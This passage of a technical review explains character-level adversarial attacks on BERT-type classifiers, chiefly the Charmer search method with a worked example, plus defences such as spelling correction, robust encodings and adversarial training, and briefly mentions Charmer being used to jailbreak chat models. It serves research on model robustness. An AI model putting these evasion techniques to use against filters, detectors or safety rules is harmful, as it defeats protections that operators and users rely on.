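People remained far more accurate than BERT on the attacked news items, so most of these items are genuine adversarial examples. But human accuracy on AG News fell by 9.5 percentage points, compared with less than two for articles altered by HotFlip. CWBA seems to have damaged a minority of items enough to mislead readers too.

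The edits are also easy to see, since readers identified more than 90% of the altered words in every dataset. Some are hard to undo, though. In one Yelp review, "stating" became "staging", an ordinary English word, so a reader can only spot the error from context.

CWBA's 17.3 edits change about 7% to 8% of the characters in an average AG News item, compared with 4.18% for HotFlip. CWBA can alter at most 15 words, so it must average more than one edit per altered word. In a 33-word item that Liu and colleagues print, the attack alters only two words, including "economy", which becomes "econ0my". An item of that length would look badly garbled with 17 edits.

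Readers can usually still recognise a news item's topic after 17 edits. But 17 edits is more than a slight change to a short item, so the fall to 3.2% accuracy is little evidence of how accurate BERT is on text with one or two typos. The IMDB result is stronger evidence of fragility. CWBA can alter at most 15 words per review, or about 7% of a review of around 215 words, and BERT's accuracy still fell from 93.0% to 5.4%.

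## Charmer: a stronger attack without gradients

In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared CWBA with their own attack, Charmer, which submits altered texts to the classifier and uses no gradients. On AG News, Charmer turned more of BERT's correct answers into wrong ones than CWBA did. It also needed about four edits per news item, compared with about sixteen for CWBA.

### One round of the search

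Charmer first places a blank before, between and after the characters of a text, which turns L characters into a string of 2L + 1 positions. With a dot for each blank, Hello becomes ·H·e·l·l·o·. Every edit is then a replacement, since replacing a blank with a character inserts that character and replacing a character with a blank deletes it. Charmer removes the remaining blanks before passing the text to the classifier.

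The loss is the same margin that AdvChar and CWBA use, but with the sign reversed (highest wrong score minus correct score), so it is negative while the classifier is right. Each round has four steps:

1. Put a space at each position in turn (or a blank, if the position already holds a space), run the classifier and record the loss.
2. Keep the 20 positions with the highest losses.
3. Try every character in the alphabet, and a blank, at each of those 20 positions.
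4. Keep the altered text with the highest loss. Stop if the classifier gets it wrong, and otherwise start another round from that text.

In this example, a classifier correctly labels the two-word review "a gem" as positive, with a loss of −3.0. The losses are invented, and ␣ marks a space.

| Position | Holds | Text after the test edit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · | ␣a␣gem | −3.0 |
| 2 | a | ␣␣gem | −2.8 |
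| 3 | · | a␣␣gem | −3.0 |
| 4 | ␣ | agem | −1.6 |
| 5 | · | a␣␣gem | −3.0 |
| 6 | g | a␣␣em | −0.9 |
| 7 | · | a␣g␣em | −1.2 |
| 8 | e | a␣g␣m | −0.7 |
| 9 | · | a␣ge␣m | −1.4 |
| 10 | m | a␣ge␣ | −1.1 |
| 11 | · | a␣gem␣ | −3.0 |

Suppose Charmer keeps only two positions, 8 and 6, and the alphabet is a, e, g, m and the space. It tries six symbols at each position, including the blank. Suppose "a gam" has the highest loss of the twelve candidates, at −0.2. The classifier is still right, so Charmer keeps "a gam" and scores all 11 positions again, since the first edit may have changed which positions matter. The first round took 23 runs of the classifier, compared with 66 for trying every symbol at every position.

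The saving is larger on real text. An average SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions and the alphabet has 55 characters, so a round takes about 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 runs instead of nearly 12,000. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 positions because keeping more raised the success rate only slightly. Choosing positions by the test edit worked better than choosing them at random for every number they tried.

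The test edit can miss vulnerable positions. BERT's tokenizer ignores extra spaces, so a space at the edge of a word leaves BERT's input unchanged, as at positions 1, 3, 5 and 11 above, but a letter there can still affect the prediction. Charmer partly compensates by keeping 20 positions. In one SST-2 example, it flipped the classification of "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" by changing "bleak" to "ableak", an edit at such a position. Charmer-Fast, a faster version, keeps only the best position and would usually miss this edit.

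### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked publicly available models that the makers of TextAttack had fine-tuned. They used up to 1,000 texts per dataset and ran the rival attacks with their default settings. Charmer could make up to 20 edits on AG News and up to 10 on the other datasets. These are their 2024 results for BERT, with average edits and seconds per text:

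| Attack | AG News: success | Edits | Seconds | SST-2: success | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 | 90.94% | 2.22 | 4.86 |
| CWBA | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.15 | 72.92% | 8.55 | 33.81 |
| TextGrad | 85.85% | 55.38 | 7.98 | 94.04% | 21.61 | 19.94 |
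| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 |
| TextBugger | 50.85% | 19.79 | 1.53 | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 |

TextGrad is a gradient-guided attack that replaces whole tokens, which explains its large edit counts. The TextGrad paper reports that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

The other three datasets consist of sentence pairs. In MNLI and RTE the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence answers a question. The attacks could alter only one sentence of each pair. The table gives success rates on BERT first, then on RoBERTa. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not run CWBA on these three datasets.

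| Attack | AG News | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.5 / 96.9 | 100 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 | 97.7 / 97.9 | 97.0 / 97.2 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.9 / 91.9 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 94.7 / 97.0 | 89.6 / 91.7 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.0 / 88.9 | 90.9 / 92.9 | 57.6 / 52.8 | 17.7 / 17.5 | 62.2 / 49.3 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5 / 56.8 | 81.4 / 84.3 | 84.9 / 78.4 | 71.6 / 64.3 | 65.7 / 62.7 |
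| TextBugger | 50.9 / 51.2 | 68.5 / 61.1 | 85.4 / 86.4 | 75.8 / 67.4 | 74.1 / 71.4 |
| TextGrad | 85.9 / 78.8 | 94.0 / 95.5 | 93.7 / 95.4 | 77.4 / 76.8 | 81.8 / 74.0 |
| CWBA | 86.7 / 81.4 | 72.9 / 49.8 | – | – | – |

RoBERTa is barely harder to break than BERT. Charmer needed an average of 3.73 edits on AG News, compared with 3.68 for BERT, and 1.76 edits on SST-2, compared with 1.47.

The attacks had different edit limits and could make different kinds of edits, so the tables don't compare their search methods under equal conditions. But Charmer had a higher success rate than CWBA and made fewer edits on both models and both datasets, so a tighter edit limit on Charmer can't explain CWBA's lower success rate.

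#### Are the edits fair?

Charmer's most common edits put punctuation or symbols into words. These edits are well suited to attacking BERT because its tokenizer always splits a word at a punctuation mark. In one review, "Nolan" becomes "no$an". In another, "a charming and often affecting journey" becomes "a %harming and often affecting journey". The percent sign becomes its own token and leaves "harming", a real word with the opposite sentiment.

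Some edits may also change the right answer. In one MNLI sentence about articles that "are not able to be searched", Charmer turns "not" into "Got", and a reader could easily miss the lost negation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the texts' similarity with a sentence-embedding model instead of asking people, so we don't know how many of the successes a reader would reject. The 100% success rate on MNLI is probably inflated by such edits, because its sentences are short and a single word often decides the answer.

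The result on SST-2 hardly depends on odd symbols, though. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer under rules much like those of the 2019 misspelling attack. It could use only lowercase English letters, could not touch the first or last letter of a word or any word shorter than four letters, and could edit each word only once. It still broke 96.65% of BERT's correct answers, with 1.86 edits on average. (The same rules matter much more when a spelling corrector stands in front of BERT.)

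### Why did CWBA do worse than in its own paper?

In 2022 Liu and colleagues reported accuracy under attack that implies a success rate of 96.6% for CWBA on BERT and AG News, about ten points higher than in the 2024 test. The gap is similar for RoBERTa and far larger for ALBERT:

| Model (AG News) | CWBA in 2022: success | Edits | CWBA in 2024: success | Edits | Charmer in 2024: success | Edits |
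|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.6% | 17.3 | 86.7% | 15.7 | 98.5% | 3.7 |
| RoBERTa | 92.1% | 20.1 | 81.4% | 13.7 | 96.9% | 3.7 |
| ALBERT | 97.0% | 14.5 | 58.0% | 22.7 | 97.1% | 2.5 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts at random and Abad Rocamora and colleagues took the first 1,000, but a ten-point gap is several times the sampling error expected with samples of that size.

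The target models are a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their own, and the public BERT model may be harder to break. The five other attacks that both papers ran on BERT and AG News also did worse in 2024. DeepWordBug's success rate fell from 75.1% to 60.5%, TextFooler's from 86.8% to 79.0%, and GBDA's from 96.3% to under 50%.

Stricter settings could produce the same pattern, however. DeepWordBug made 23.4 edits per text in the 2022 test and only 11.75 in the 2024 one, which suggests that its settings were stricter the second time. CWBA's edit counts, though not its success rates, are slightly less comparable between the tests, because Liu and colleagues added up the edits word by word while Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the distance between whole texts.

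CWBA may also have run in 2024 with different settings from those in its own paper. Liu and colleagues print examples with a few lookalike changes, such as "econ0my". In one news item that Abad Rocamora and colleagues print, CWBA alters eleven words, mostly by inserting rare symbols, as in "fe±rs". The visual penalty should discourage many of these changes. Charmer succeeded against BERT on the same item with two edits, changing one initial and turning "after" into ":fter".

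ALBERT was the easiest model for CWBA to attack in 2022 and the hardest in 2024. Yet Charmer needed fewer edits on ALBERT than on BERT or RoBERTa, and TextBugger succeeded more often on it, so the public ALBERT model does not seem unusually robust. The 2024 result more likely reflects a poor fit between ALBERT and the settings or code that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used for CWBA.

An attack's success rate sets only a lower limit on a model's vulnerability, and the 2024 CWBA figures make ALBERT and RoBERTa look more robust than they are. CWBA failed on 42% of the news items that ALBERT classifies correctly, while Charmer failed on less than 3%. Against RoBERTa on SST-2, CWBA failed on half of the correctly classified sentences, while Charmer failed on 0.5% and used far fewer edits.

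### Charmer with gradients

CWBA and Charmer differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether gradients are at fault. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a closer comparison in an appendix, using a version called PGA-Charmer. It keeps Charmer's way of choosing positions but uses projected gradient ascent to choose among the candidate edits.

The method tokenizes every candidate text and looks up its subword embeddings. Candidates can have different numbers of subwords, so it fills the shorter ones with rows of zeros until all the matrices are the same size. Let Êᵢ be the matrix for candidate i. PGA-Charmer gives each candidate a weight uᵢ and feeds BERT's later layers, g, the weighted average of the matrices. It then looks for the weights that solve

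maximise L( g(Σᵢ uᵢ Êᵢ), y ), with every uᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ uᵢ = 1

This is the same technique as CWBA's mixtures of subwords, applied to whole texts. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is the inner product of Êᵢ with the gradient at the mixture. PGA-Charmer moves the weights a step in the direction that raises the loss.

After a step, the weights may no longer add up to 1. The projection corrects this by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative result to zero. If a step gives weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1. At the end, PGA-Charmer picks the candidate with the largest weight.

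These are the 2024 results on BERT:

| Dataset | PGA-Charmer: success | Edits | Seconds | Charmer: success | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.94% | 7.33 | 8.15 | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |
| SST-2 | 97.52% | 2.68 | 1.09 | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| MNLI | 99.05% | 2.11 | 0.85 | 100% | 1.14 | 1.45 |
| QNLI | 81.19% | 3.46 | 5.15 | 97.68% | 1.94 | 9.19 |
| RTE | 72.64% | 1.53 | 0.65 | 97.01% | 1.55 | 2.50 |

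PGA-Charmer succeeded less often on every dataset and needed nearly twice as many edits on four of them. The near tie in edits on RTE is misleading because the averages exclude texts where the attack failed, and PGA-Charmer failed on many more of the hard ones. It saved a lot of time on the sentence pairs but only 7% on AG News, probably because its weaker edits meant it needed more rounds.

This is the best available evidence on whether gradients help to choose a character edit for BERT, and it suggests that using them works less well than trying the candidates. However, it tests only one method with one group's settings. The gradient version still beat CWBA on SST-2 by almost 25 percentage points with less than a third of the edits, so much of CWBA's weakness must come from its own design, its settings or both.

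The experiment doesn't test using gradients to choose positions, though they helped with this in Adv-BERT and in CWBA's ablation. Charmer's test edits take about 214 of the 1,334 runs in an average SST-2 round, so a gradient that ranked positions as well as these edits do would cut the work by about a sixth, or by almost four fifths for Charmer-Fast.

### What a gradient misses when a word splits

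Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not explain why the gradient version did worse. Retokenization offers a plausible reason, which is easiest to see with a simpler attack that computes one gradient on the original text and uses it to predict the effect of each edit. Take the sentence "flights to boston leave daily" and change "boston" to "bosfon":

| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flights | flights |
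| 2 | to | to |
| 3 | boston | bo |
| 4 | leave | ##sf |
| 5 | daily | ##on |
| 6 | – | leave |
| 7 | – | daily |

A row-by-row estimate treats the edit as replacing three tokens, including "leave" with ##sf and "daily" with ##on. It therefore includes a predicted effect for losing each of these two words, even though both are still in the sentence, two places later, and BERT can probably handle the shift. It includes nothing for rows 6 and 7, because the original sentence has no such rows and so no gradient for them.

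Matching the rows by word would remove the false replacements, but the estimate for the misspelled word would still be unreliable. The misspelling's effect depends on how BERT's layers combine all three pieces, and a slope measured on the intact word can't predict that.

PGA-Charmer avoids part of this problem because it works with the embeddings of texts the tokenizer has already split. But it averages them row by row. If some candidates leave "boston" whole and others break it up, row 4 of the mixture blends "leave" with ##sf, and the last rows blend real words with zeros. The gradient at such a mixture may favour candidates that do little damage on their own. This effect should fade as one candidate takes most of the weight, but by then the search may have settled on the wrong one.

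This difficulty affects HotFlip's estimates less, because editing one word leaves the input slots of the other words in place.

### Do the edits carry over to other models?

Texts that Charmer builds to fool one model mostly fail to fool another. The highest transfer rate that Abad Rocamora and colleagues found in 2024 was 55.48%, for MNLI texts built to fool BERT and tested on RoBERTa. On AG News, no combination of models exceeded 9.77%. TextFooler's synonym replacements transferred about as poorly.

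Charmer stops as soon as the first model misclassifies the text, even by a narrow margin, so a slightly different model may still classify it correctly. AdvChar's loss favoured confident errors, and its texts transferred much better between Chinese BERT classifiers, although those models were also more alike. BERT and RoBERTa have different tokenizers, so the same typo can split a word into different pieces.

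RoBERTa therefore correctly classifies most adversarial AG News texts built on other models, but this protects it only from an attacker who can't query it. When Charmer attacked RoBERTa directly, it turned 96.88% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

### Character attacks since Charmer

Two papers from 2025 bear on this comparison, but neither provides a new ranking of character attacks on BERT. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which studies the text encoder of the image-and-text model CLIP, reviews character-level attacks from 2018 onward, and Charmer is the most recent one it lists. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) aims to make query-based attacks more efficient. It focuses on replacing words, though its authors expect the method to extend to characters. If it does, it could reduce the number of runs Charmer needs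 to score positions, which is more than 200 per round even on a short film review, and so weaken the main practical argument for using gradients.

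## BERT behind spelling correction, robust encodings and adversarial training

Charmer's success rates of 97% to 100% are for BERT models with no defence. A defender can correct the text before it reaches BERT, replace the part of BERT that turns text into embeddings, or retrain BERT on attacked texts. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, two spelling defences from 2019 and 2020 worked so well that character attacks lost much of their relevance. When they tested both defences against Charmer in 2024, most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could use a wider range of edits.

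### Correcting the spelling first

The corrector that Pruthi and colleagues built in 2019 is a small recurrent network that takes a whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, regardless of order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation. A missing or added letter changes the representation, and the network uses the surrounding words to help predict the original. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews with random misspellings added.

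The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and labels everything else "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling an unknown word: passing it on as typed, falling back on a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replacing it with "a", which carries no sentiment.

They compared these options on word error rate, the share of words that the corrector gets wrong, and on a quantity they call sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, they made every permitted misspelling of one word in a sentence, counted how many different inputs reached the classifier, and divided by the number of misspellings. If 50 misspellings lead to 5 different inputs, the sensitivity is 10%. These are the 2019 results for BERT on film reviews, when the attacker could use any of the four kinds of edit:

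| Treatment of unknown words | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass on as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Consult the larger network | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Replacing unknown words with "a" protected BERT best, even though the larger network recognised more words correctly. It probably did so because it left the attacker with the fewest different inputs to try. The success rate of one-edit attacks fell from 49.3% to 15.1%. Letter swaps did no damage, because the corrector ignores the order of the inner letters.

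The spelling corrector lowered clean accuracy by two points on film reviews. On paraphrase detection it lowered clean accuracy by five points (89% to 84%), because it altered some correctly spelled names.

### One code for a word and its typos

The method in *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives an attacker even fewer ways to change BERT's input. It replaces each word with a code that the word shares with its typos, and BERT receives only the codes. If "delightful" and all its typos have the same code, misspelling it cannot change BERT's answer.

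Different words can share a typo. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". If those two words have different codes, a typo can move the input from one code to the other, but if they have the same code, BERT can't distinguish them. Jones and colleagues call the first concern stability (a word's typos should lead to few codes) and the second fidelity (different words should keep different codes).

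They built the codes in five steps:

1. Take 100,000 common English words and link any two that share a typo. A typo is one insertion, deletion, replacement or swap that leaves the first and last letters in place.
2. Put each word in its own cluster. Repeatedly merge the two linked clusters whose merger most improves a score that combines stability and fidelity, and stop when no merger improves it.
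3. Use the most common word in each cluster as the cluster's code.
4. Give each typo the code of the most common word it could have come from. Replace any other unfamiliar string with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word.
5. Fine-tune BERT on the encoded training texts.

The score is γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, with γ set to 0.3, where

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_w‖²

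Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of codes its typos can map to. The word's one-hot vector is v_w, and μ_w is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in the word's cluster.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "at", with frequency 0.9, and "abet", with frequency 0.1. The typo "aet" could come from either, so it gets the code for "at". Typos of "abet" can map to two codes and typos of "at" to only one, so Stab is −(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −1.1. Merging the words raises Stab to −1 but lowers Fid from 0 to −0.18. The score rises by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.016, so the method merges them. BERT will then mostly treat "abet" as "at", which does little harm because "abet" is rare.

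A simpler version of the method maximises stability alone by giving all the words in a linked chain the same code. "At" and "about" share a code because both are linked to "abet", although they have no typo in common.

Jones and colleagues let the attacker put one typo in every word of a sentence. "The movie was miserable" alone has more than 431 million permitted versions. But these versions usually lead to only a few encoded sentences, so Jones and colleagues could run BERT on all of them and get an exact result. For 66% of the SST-2 sentences, every permitted version had the same encoding. The 2020 results, for SST-2 and for the average of six language tasks, were:

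| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | Six tasks, clean | Six tasks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 8.7% | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| Training on random typos | 92.2% | 17.1% | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 89.6% | 53.2% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Encodings, stability only | 80.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Encodings, balanced | 83.1% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures under attack are exact for the encodings, but those for the other defences come from a limited search, and a full search would lower them. The encodings' advantage is therefore at least as large as in the table.

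Robust encodings lowered BERT's clean accuracy by about ten points on average, and by 15.5 points on MNLI. On RTE, which has two possible answers, BERT with the balanced encodings was 49.8% accurate under attack, no better than guessing.

### MockingBERT

Spelling correctors and robust encodings discard the original spelling, so BERT can't recover from a wrong guess. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) instead replaced BERT's tokenizer and embedding table and left the rest of the model unchanged.

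Their replacement is a network with three LSTM layers that reads the text character by character, including spaces. At each character it estimates the probability that a subword ends there and produces a vector of 768 numbers. Wherever the probability is at least 0.5, BERT receives that vector as a subword embedding. Jezabek and Singh misspelled clean sentences and trained the network to produce the subword embeddings that BERT normally uses for the originals.

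They tested it with a query-based attack that picks words far more common in one category of text than in the others. The attack could alter up to ten words, with one edit each and four attempts per word. Each cell below gives three accuracies for BERT in 2022, each measured on 500 texts: on clean text, under letter edits, and when the attack could also add or remove spaces.

| Defence | IMDb | SST-2 | Yelp |
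|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 / 60.6 / 58.6 | 91.4 / 42.2 / 38.8 | 95.2 / 71.2 / 70.4 |
| Robust encodings, balanced | 78.6 / 72.0 / 53.8 | 75.8 / 72.6 / 33.8 | 90.4 / 86.4 / 71.0 |
| MockingBERT | 86.8 / 70.6 / 69.0 | 86.2 / 57.0 / 56.8 | 95.2 / 88.6 / 89.8 |

Robust encodings were by far the best defence against letter edits on SST-2, but when the attack could also insert spaces, their accuracy fell from 72.6% to 33.8%, below that of undefended BERT. The encodings treat each string between two spaces as a word. A space inside "delightful" splits it into two strings, and neither is one of the typos that share a code with "delightful".

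MockingBERT lost little clean accuracy. It also coped with attacks that used spaces, but only because its training included them. When it was trained without spaces, its accuracy on IMDb fell to 60.2% under an attack that could use them. With no misspellings in its training, it did worse than ordinary BERT under attack. The design therefore helps BERT learn to handle particular kinds of misspelling, but may not protect it against others.

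The attack was also mild, running the classifier at most 40 times per text. When Jezabek and Singh let it alter up to 40 words instead of ten, undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDb fell from about 60% to 26.6%. There seems to be no published test of MockingBERT against Charmer, which runs the classifier more than a thousand times per round.

### The 2024 retest with Charmer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the spelling corrector in front of a public BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 and trained another BERT on the balanced encodings. Charmer could query each defended system as a whole and make up to ten edits per sentence. They first ran it under five restrictions, which they derived from the tests in the two defence papers:

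- Never edit the same word twice.
- Never edit the first letter of a word.
- Never edit the last letter of a word.
- Never edit a word with fewer than four characters.
- Use only lowercase English letters.

They then lifted one restriction at a time while keeping the other four, and finally lifted all five. The table shows Charmer's success rates:

| Restrictions on the attacker | Spelling corrector | Robust encodings |
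|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Short words allowed | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Last letters allowed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First letters allowed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Under all five restrictions, robust encodings worked as Jones and colleagues had claimed. Accuracy was 83.94% on clean text and about 83.1% under attack. When the attack could use other characters, accuracy fell to 1.6%.

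The corrector was much weaker even under the restrictions, with 26.3% accuracy under attack, although undefended BERT had only 3.1%. Charmer's 70.34% success rate is far above the 15.1% that Pruthi and colleagues found for one edit, partly because Charmer could make up to ten edits. It could also replace a letter with any other, whereas the 2019 attack could only use neighbouring keys.

With no restrictions on the attack, the corrector seems to have made BERT easier to fool. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits with the corrector, compared with 1.47 for undefended BERT. An average of 1.28 means that at least 72% of the sentences needed only one edit, whereas Charmer's one-edit success rate against undefended BERT was 64.02%. One possible reason is that the corrector can turn an unfamiliar string into "a" or an unrelated word, which removes any part of the original word that BERT might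 have used.

Repeated edits may be more dangerous to robust encodings than the 5.46% suggests. A permitted typo usually leaves the encoding unchanged, so the first edit gives Charmer no information about which word to attack. A second edit to the same word could turn it into the mask token, but Charmer chooses one edit at a time and has little basis for choosing an important word first. A search that tried pairs of edits within each word would probably succeed more often.

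### Are the restrictions reasonable?

Pruthi and colleagues based their restrictions on reading research that found people can understand words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. The restrictions are meant to keep each word readable, and readers in the 2019 study could still tell the sentiment of nearly all the attacked reviews. The restrictions also block some edits that would unfairly change a word's meaning. The length and last-letter rules each stop "not" from becoming "now", and the first-letter rule stops "charming" from becoming "harming".

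Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a sentence can stay clear when one of its words is damaged, so a rule that protects every word is stricter than necessary. They also point out that attackers add and remove spaces in practice. But no readers checked the successful unrestricted attacks, so some may have changed the sentence's correct label.

The result for other characters largely avoids this dispute, because Charmer still had to follow the remaining four rules, which barred it from changing short words or the ends of long ones and from editing any word more than once. A reader can recover "delightful" from "delig%tful" about as easily as from "deligxtful", which the full set of rules allows. Readability is therefore no reason to call the rise from 0.96% to 98.09% unfair to the defence.

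The length rule, by contrast, seems worth keeping because it protects words such as "not". Lifting it barely helped the attacker and made no difference to the encodings, which already cover typos in short words.

Jones and colleagues' method could probably handle symbols inside words without losing accuracy. If "cat" and "cut" share the typo "c%t", they already share "cxt", so adding symbols to the list of typos would not link any new words. Covering edits to first and last letters would lower accuracy, because it would link many more words, such as "charming" and "harming". Handling spaces would require a different design, since the method encodes each string between spaces separately.

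### Training BERT on attacked texts

Adversarial training doesn't require a list of permitted typos when the model is in use, but the choice of training attack still matters. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes training that builds perturbations into a particular model's loss from training a general-purpose model on adversarial samples. One method of the first kind shifts the model's input in a direction that raises the loss, without adding misspelled texts to the training data.

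Early attempts at adversarial training gave poor results for BERT. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly added misspelled reviews that fooled the current model to its training data and trained it again. Accuracy after one edit rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and accuracy after two edits fell from 24.6% to 20.2%. The model learned the training examples well but did not generalize to misspellings of new words. In 2020, Jones and colleagues argued that the more effective gradient-based form of adversarial training was impossible for BERT, because different typos produce different numbers of subwords.

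In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided that problem by generating the training examples with Charmer, which needs no gradients. They trained BERT on SST-2 with one-edit attacks, using a loss that penalizes wrong answers on clean text and answers that change under attack. For comparison, they trained another version on TextGrad's whole-token replacements. They ran each kind of training from five random starting points. The last column shows the success rate of TextFooler's synonym replacements, and the accuracy column can be calculated from the two before it.

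| Training | Clean accuracy | Charmer success, one edit | Accuracy under one edit | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 33.3% | 95.16% |
| On Charmer's edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 69.5% | 95.17% |
| On TextGrad's edits | 80.94% | 67.34% | 26.4% | 71.36% |

Training on Charmer's edits more than doubled BERT's accuracy under attack. This protection did not rely on the five restrictions, as the results for robust encodings did. But the training did not protect against synonyms, and training on whole-token replacements did not protect against misspellings. The rise in Charmer's success rate from 64.02% to 67.34% is within the variation between training runs.

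The gain was much larger than in 2019, perhaps because Charmer selected strong edits throughout training. The amount of training data may also have mattered. SST-2 includes labeled phrases as well as full sentences, so it has many more training examples than the sentence-only version Pruthi and colleagues used.

Clean accuracy fell by about five points. Some of that loss may not come from adversarial training, because the figures for ordinary training match those for the public BERT model, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not train. The test also used the same one-edit attack as the training, so a different attack or a higher edit limit might raise the 20.34% figure.

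Liu and colleagues reported a larger improvement in 2022, from 3.2% to 60.3% accuracy on AG News, but against CWBA, a weaker attack than Charmer.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Full Charmer is slow to use in training. In 2025, *Robustness in Both Domains* introduced LEAF, a faster method for CLIP's text encoder. LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions in a sentence, keeps the position that most changes the encoder's output, and tries 50 random characters there. It attacked a batch of 128 sentences in 3.2 seconds, while full Charmer took 118 seconds. After one round of training, accuracy on AG News under a one-edit Charmer attack was almost the same for both methods (59.8% and 60.2%).

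LEAF raised a larger CLIP model's accuracy under the same attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. The training left out edits that created new English words, because allowing them made the model noticeably worse at classifying images. The model was also the most accurate of those tested when Charmer could make up to five edits, although it had trained on only one.

In LEAF, training on one random edit per sentence, with no search, improved accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half the 18.7-point gain from searching among 50 candidates. Cohen and colleagues argue that random noise makes poor training material because a random direction in a large embedding space is almost perpendicular to the gradient and so barely changes the loss. That argument applies to random numbers added to embeddings, but a random typo can replace a word's embedding with those of several unrelated subword pieces, which may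 be why random edits helped here.

Training on random misspellings has been less useful for BERT itself. It raised BERT's average accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 12.2% in 2020 tests by Jones and colleagues, but lowered it in tests by Pruthi and colleagues and by Jezabek and Singh.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested how well adversarial training protects BERT against attacks it has not seen. After training on a limited set of attacks, including inserted characters, BERT did almost as well against related unseen attacks as it did after training on the full set. The largest gap was 2.3 points, or about seven messages in a test set of 300, for changes to spacing. The training did not protect BERT sufficiently against attacks that exploit how computers encode characters.

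*ModernBERT*, a newer encoder of the same type, also remained vulnerable after adversarial training. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) used it to detect AI-generated text, with the threshold set so that 1% of human-written texts were wrongly flagged. When the texts contained keyboard typos, the detector identified 70.0% of the AI-generated ones, compared with 94.8% for a rival method that measures how much a text has been altered.

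The tests behind these last two results are less demanding than the CLIP test unless the attacker searches for edits that defeat the defended model. Published tests that include such a search against defended BERT-type classifiers still seem rare.

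## Whether larger models resist better

In most tests, large language models are harder to fool with a misspelling than BERT, but their advantage shrinks when the attacker searches more thoroughly. Some advantage is to be expected, because they learn from far more text than BERT did, including plenty with typos. The clearest example is Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model with about 60 times as many parameters as BERT. In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked it with several of the methods they had used on BERT.

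### Attacking a model through a prompt

A fine-tuned BERT classifier ends in a layer, trained on labeled examples of the task, that gives each category a score. Llama 2-Chat instead gives a probability for every token that could come next in a text. To make it classify film reviews, Abad Rocamora and colleagues put each review between the question "Is the given review positive or negative?" and the words "The answer is", then compared the probabilities of the two answers. The attack could edit only the review, and it succeeded if the wrong answer became more probable.

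An attack's success rate therefore depends partly on the prompt. If the wording makes the model more likely to answer "positive", negative reviews become easier to flip and positive ones harder, regardless of how well the model handles misspellings.

(The same paper also uses Charmer to get chat models to comply with harmful requests. That is a different question, because success there means that a model breaks its safety rules, not that it misclassifies a text.)

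Llama 2 takes a lot of compute to run, so the attack on it was a reduced form of Charmer-Fast. It hides each token in turn, picks the ten whose absence lowers the correct answer's score most, and tests only 40 character positions within them instead of every position in the text. It then tries every character at the best position, as Charmer-Fast does on BERT.

### BERT and Llama 2 under the same attacks

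These are the 2024 results for the three character-editing attacks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran on both models:

| Dataset | Attack | BERT: success | Edits | Llama 2: success | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
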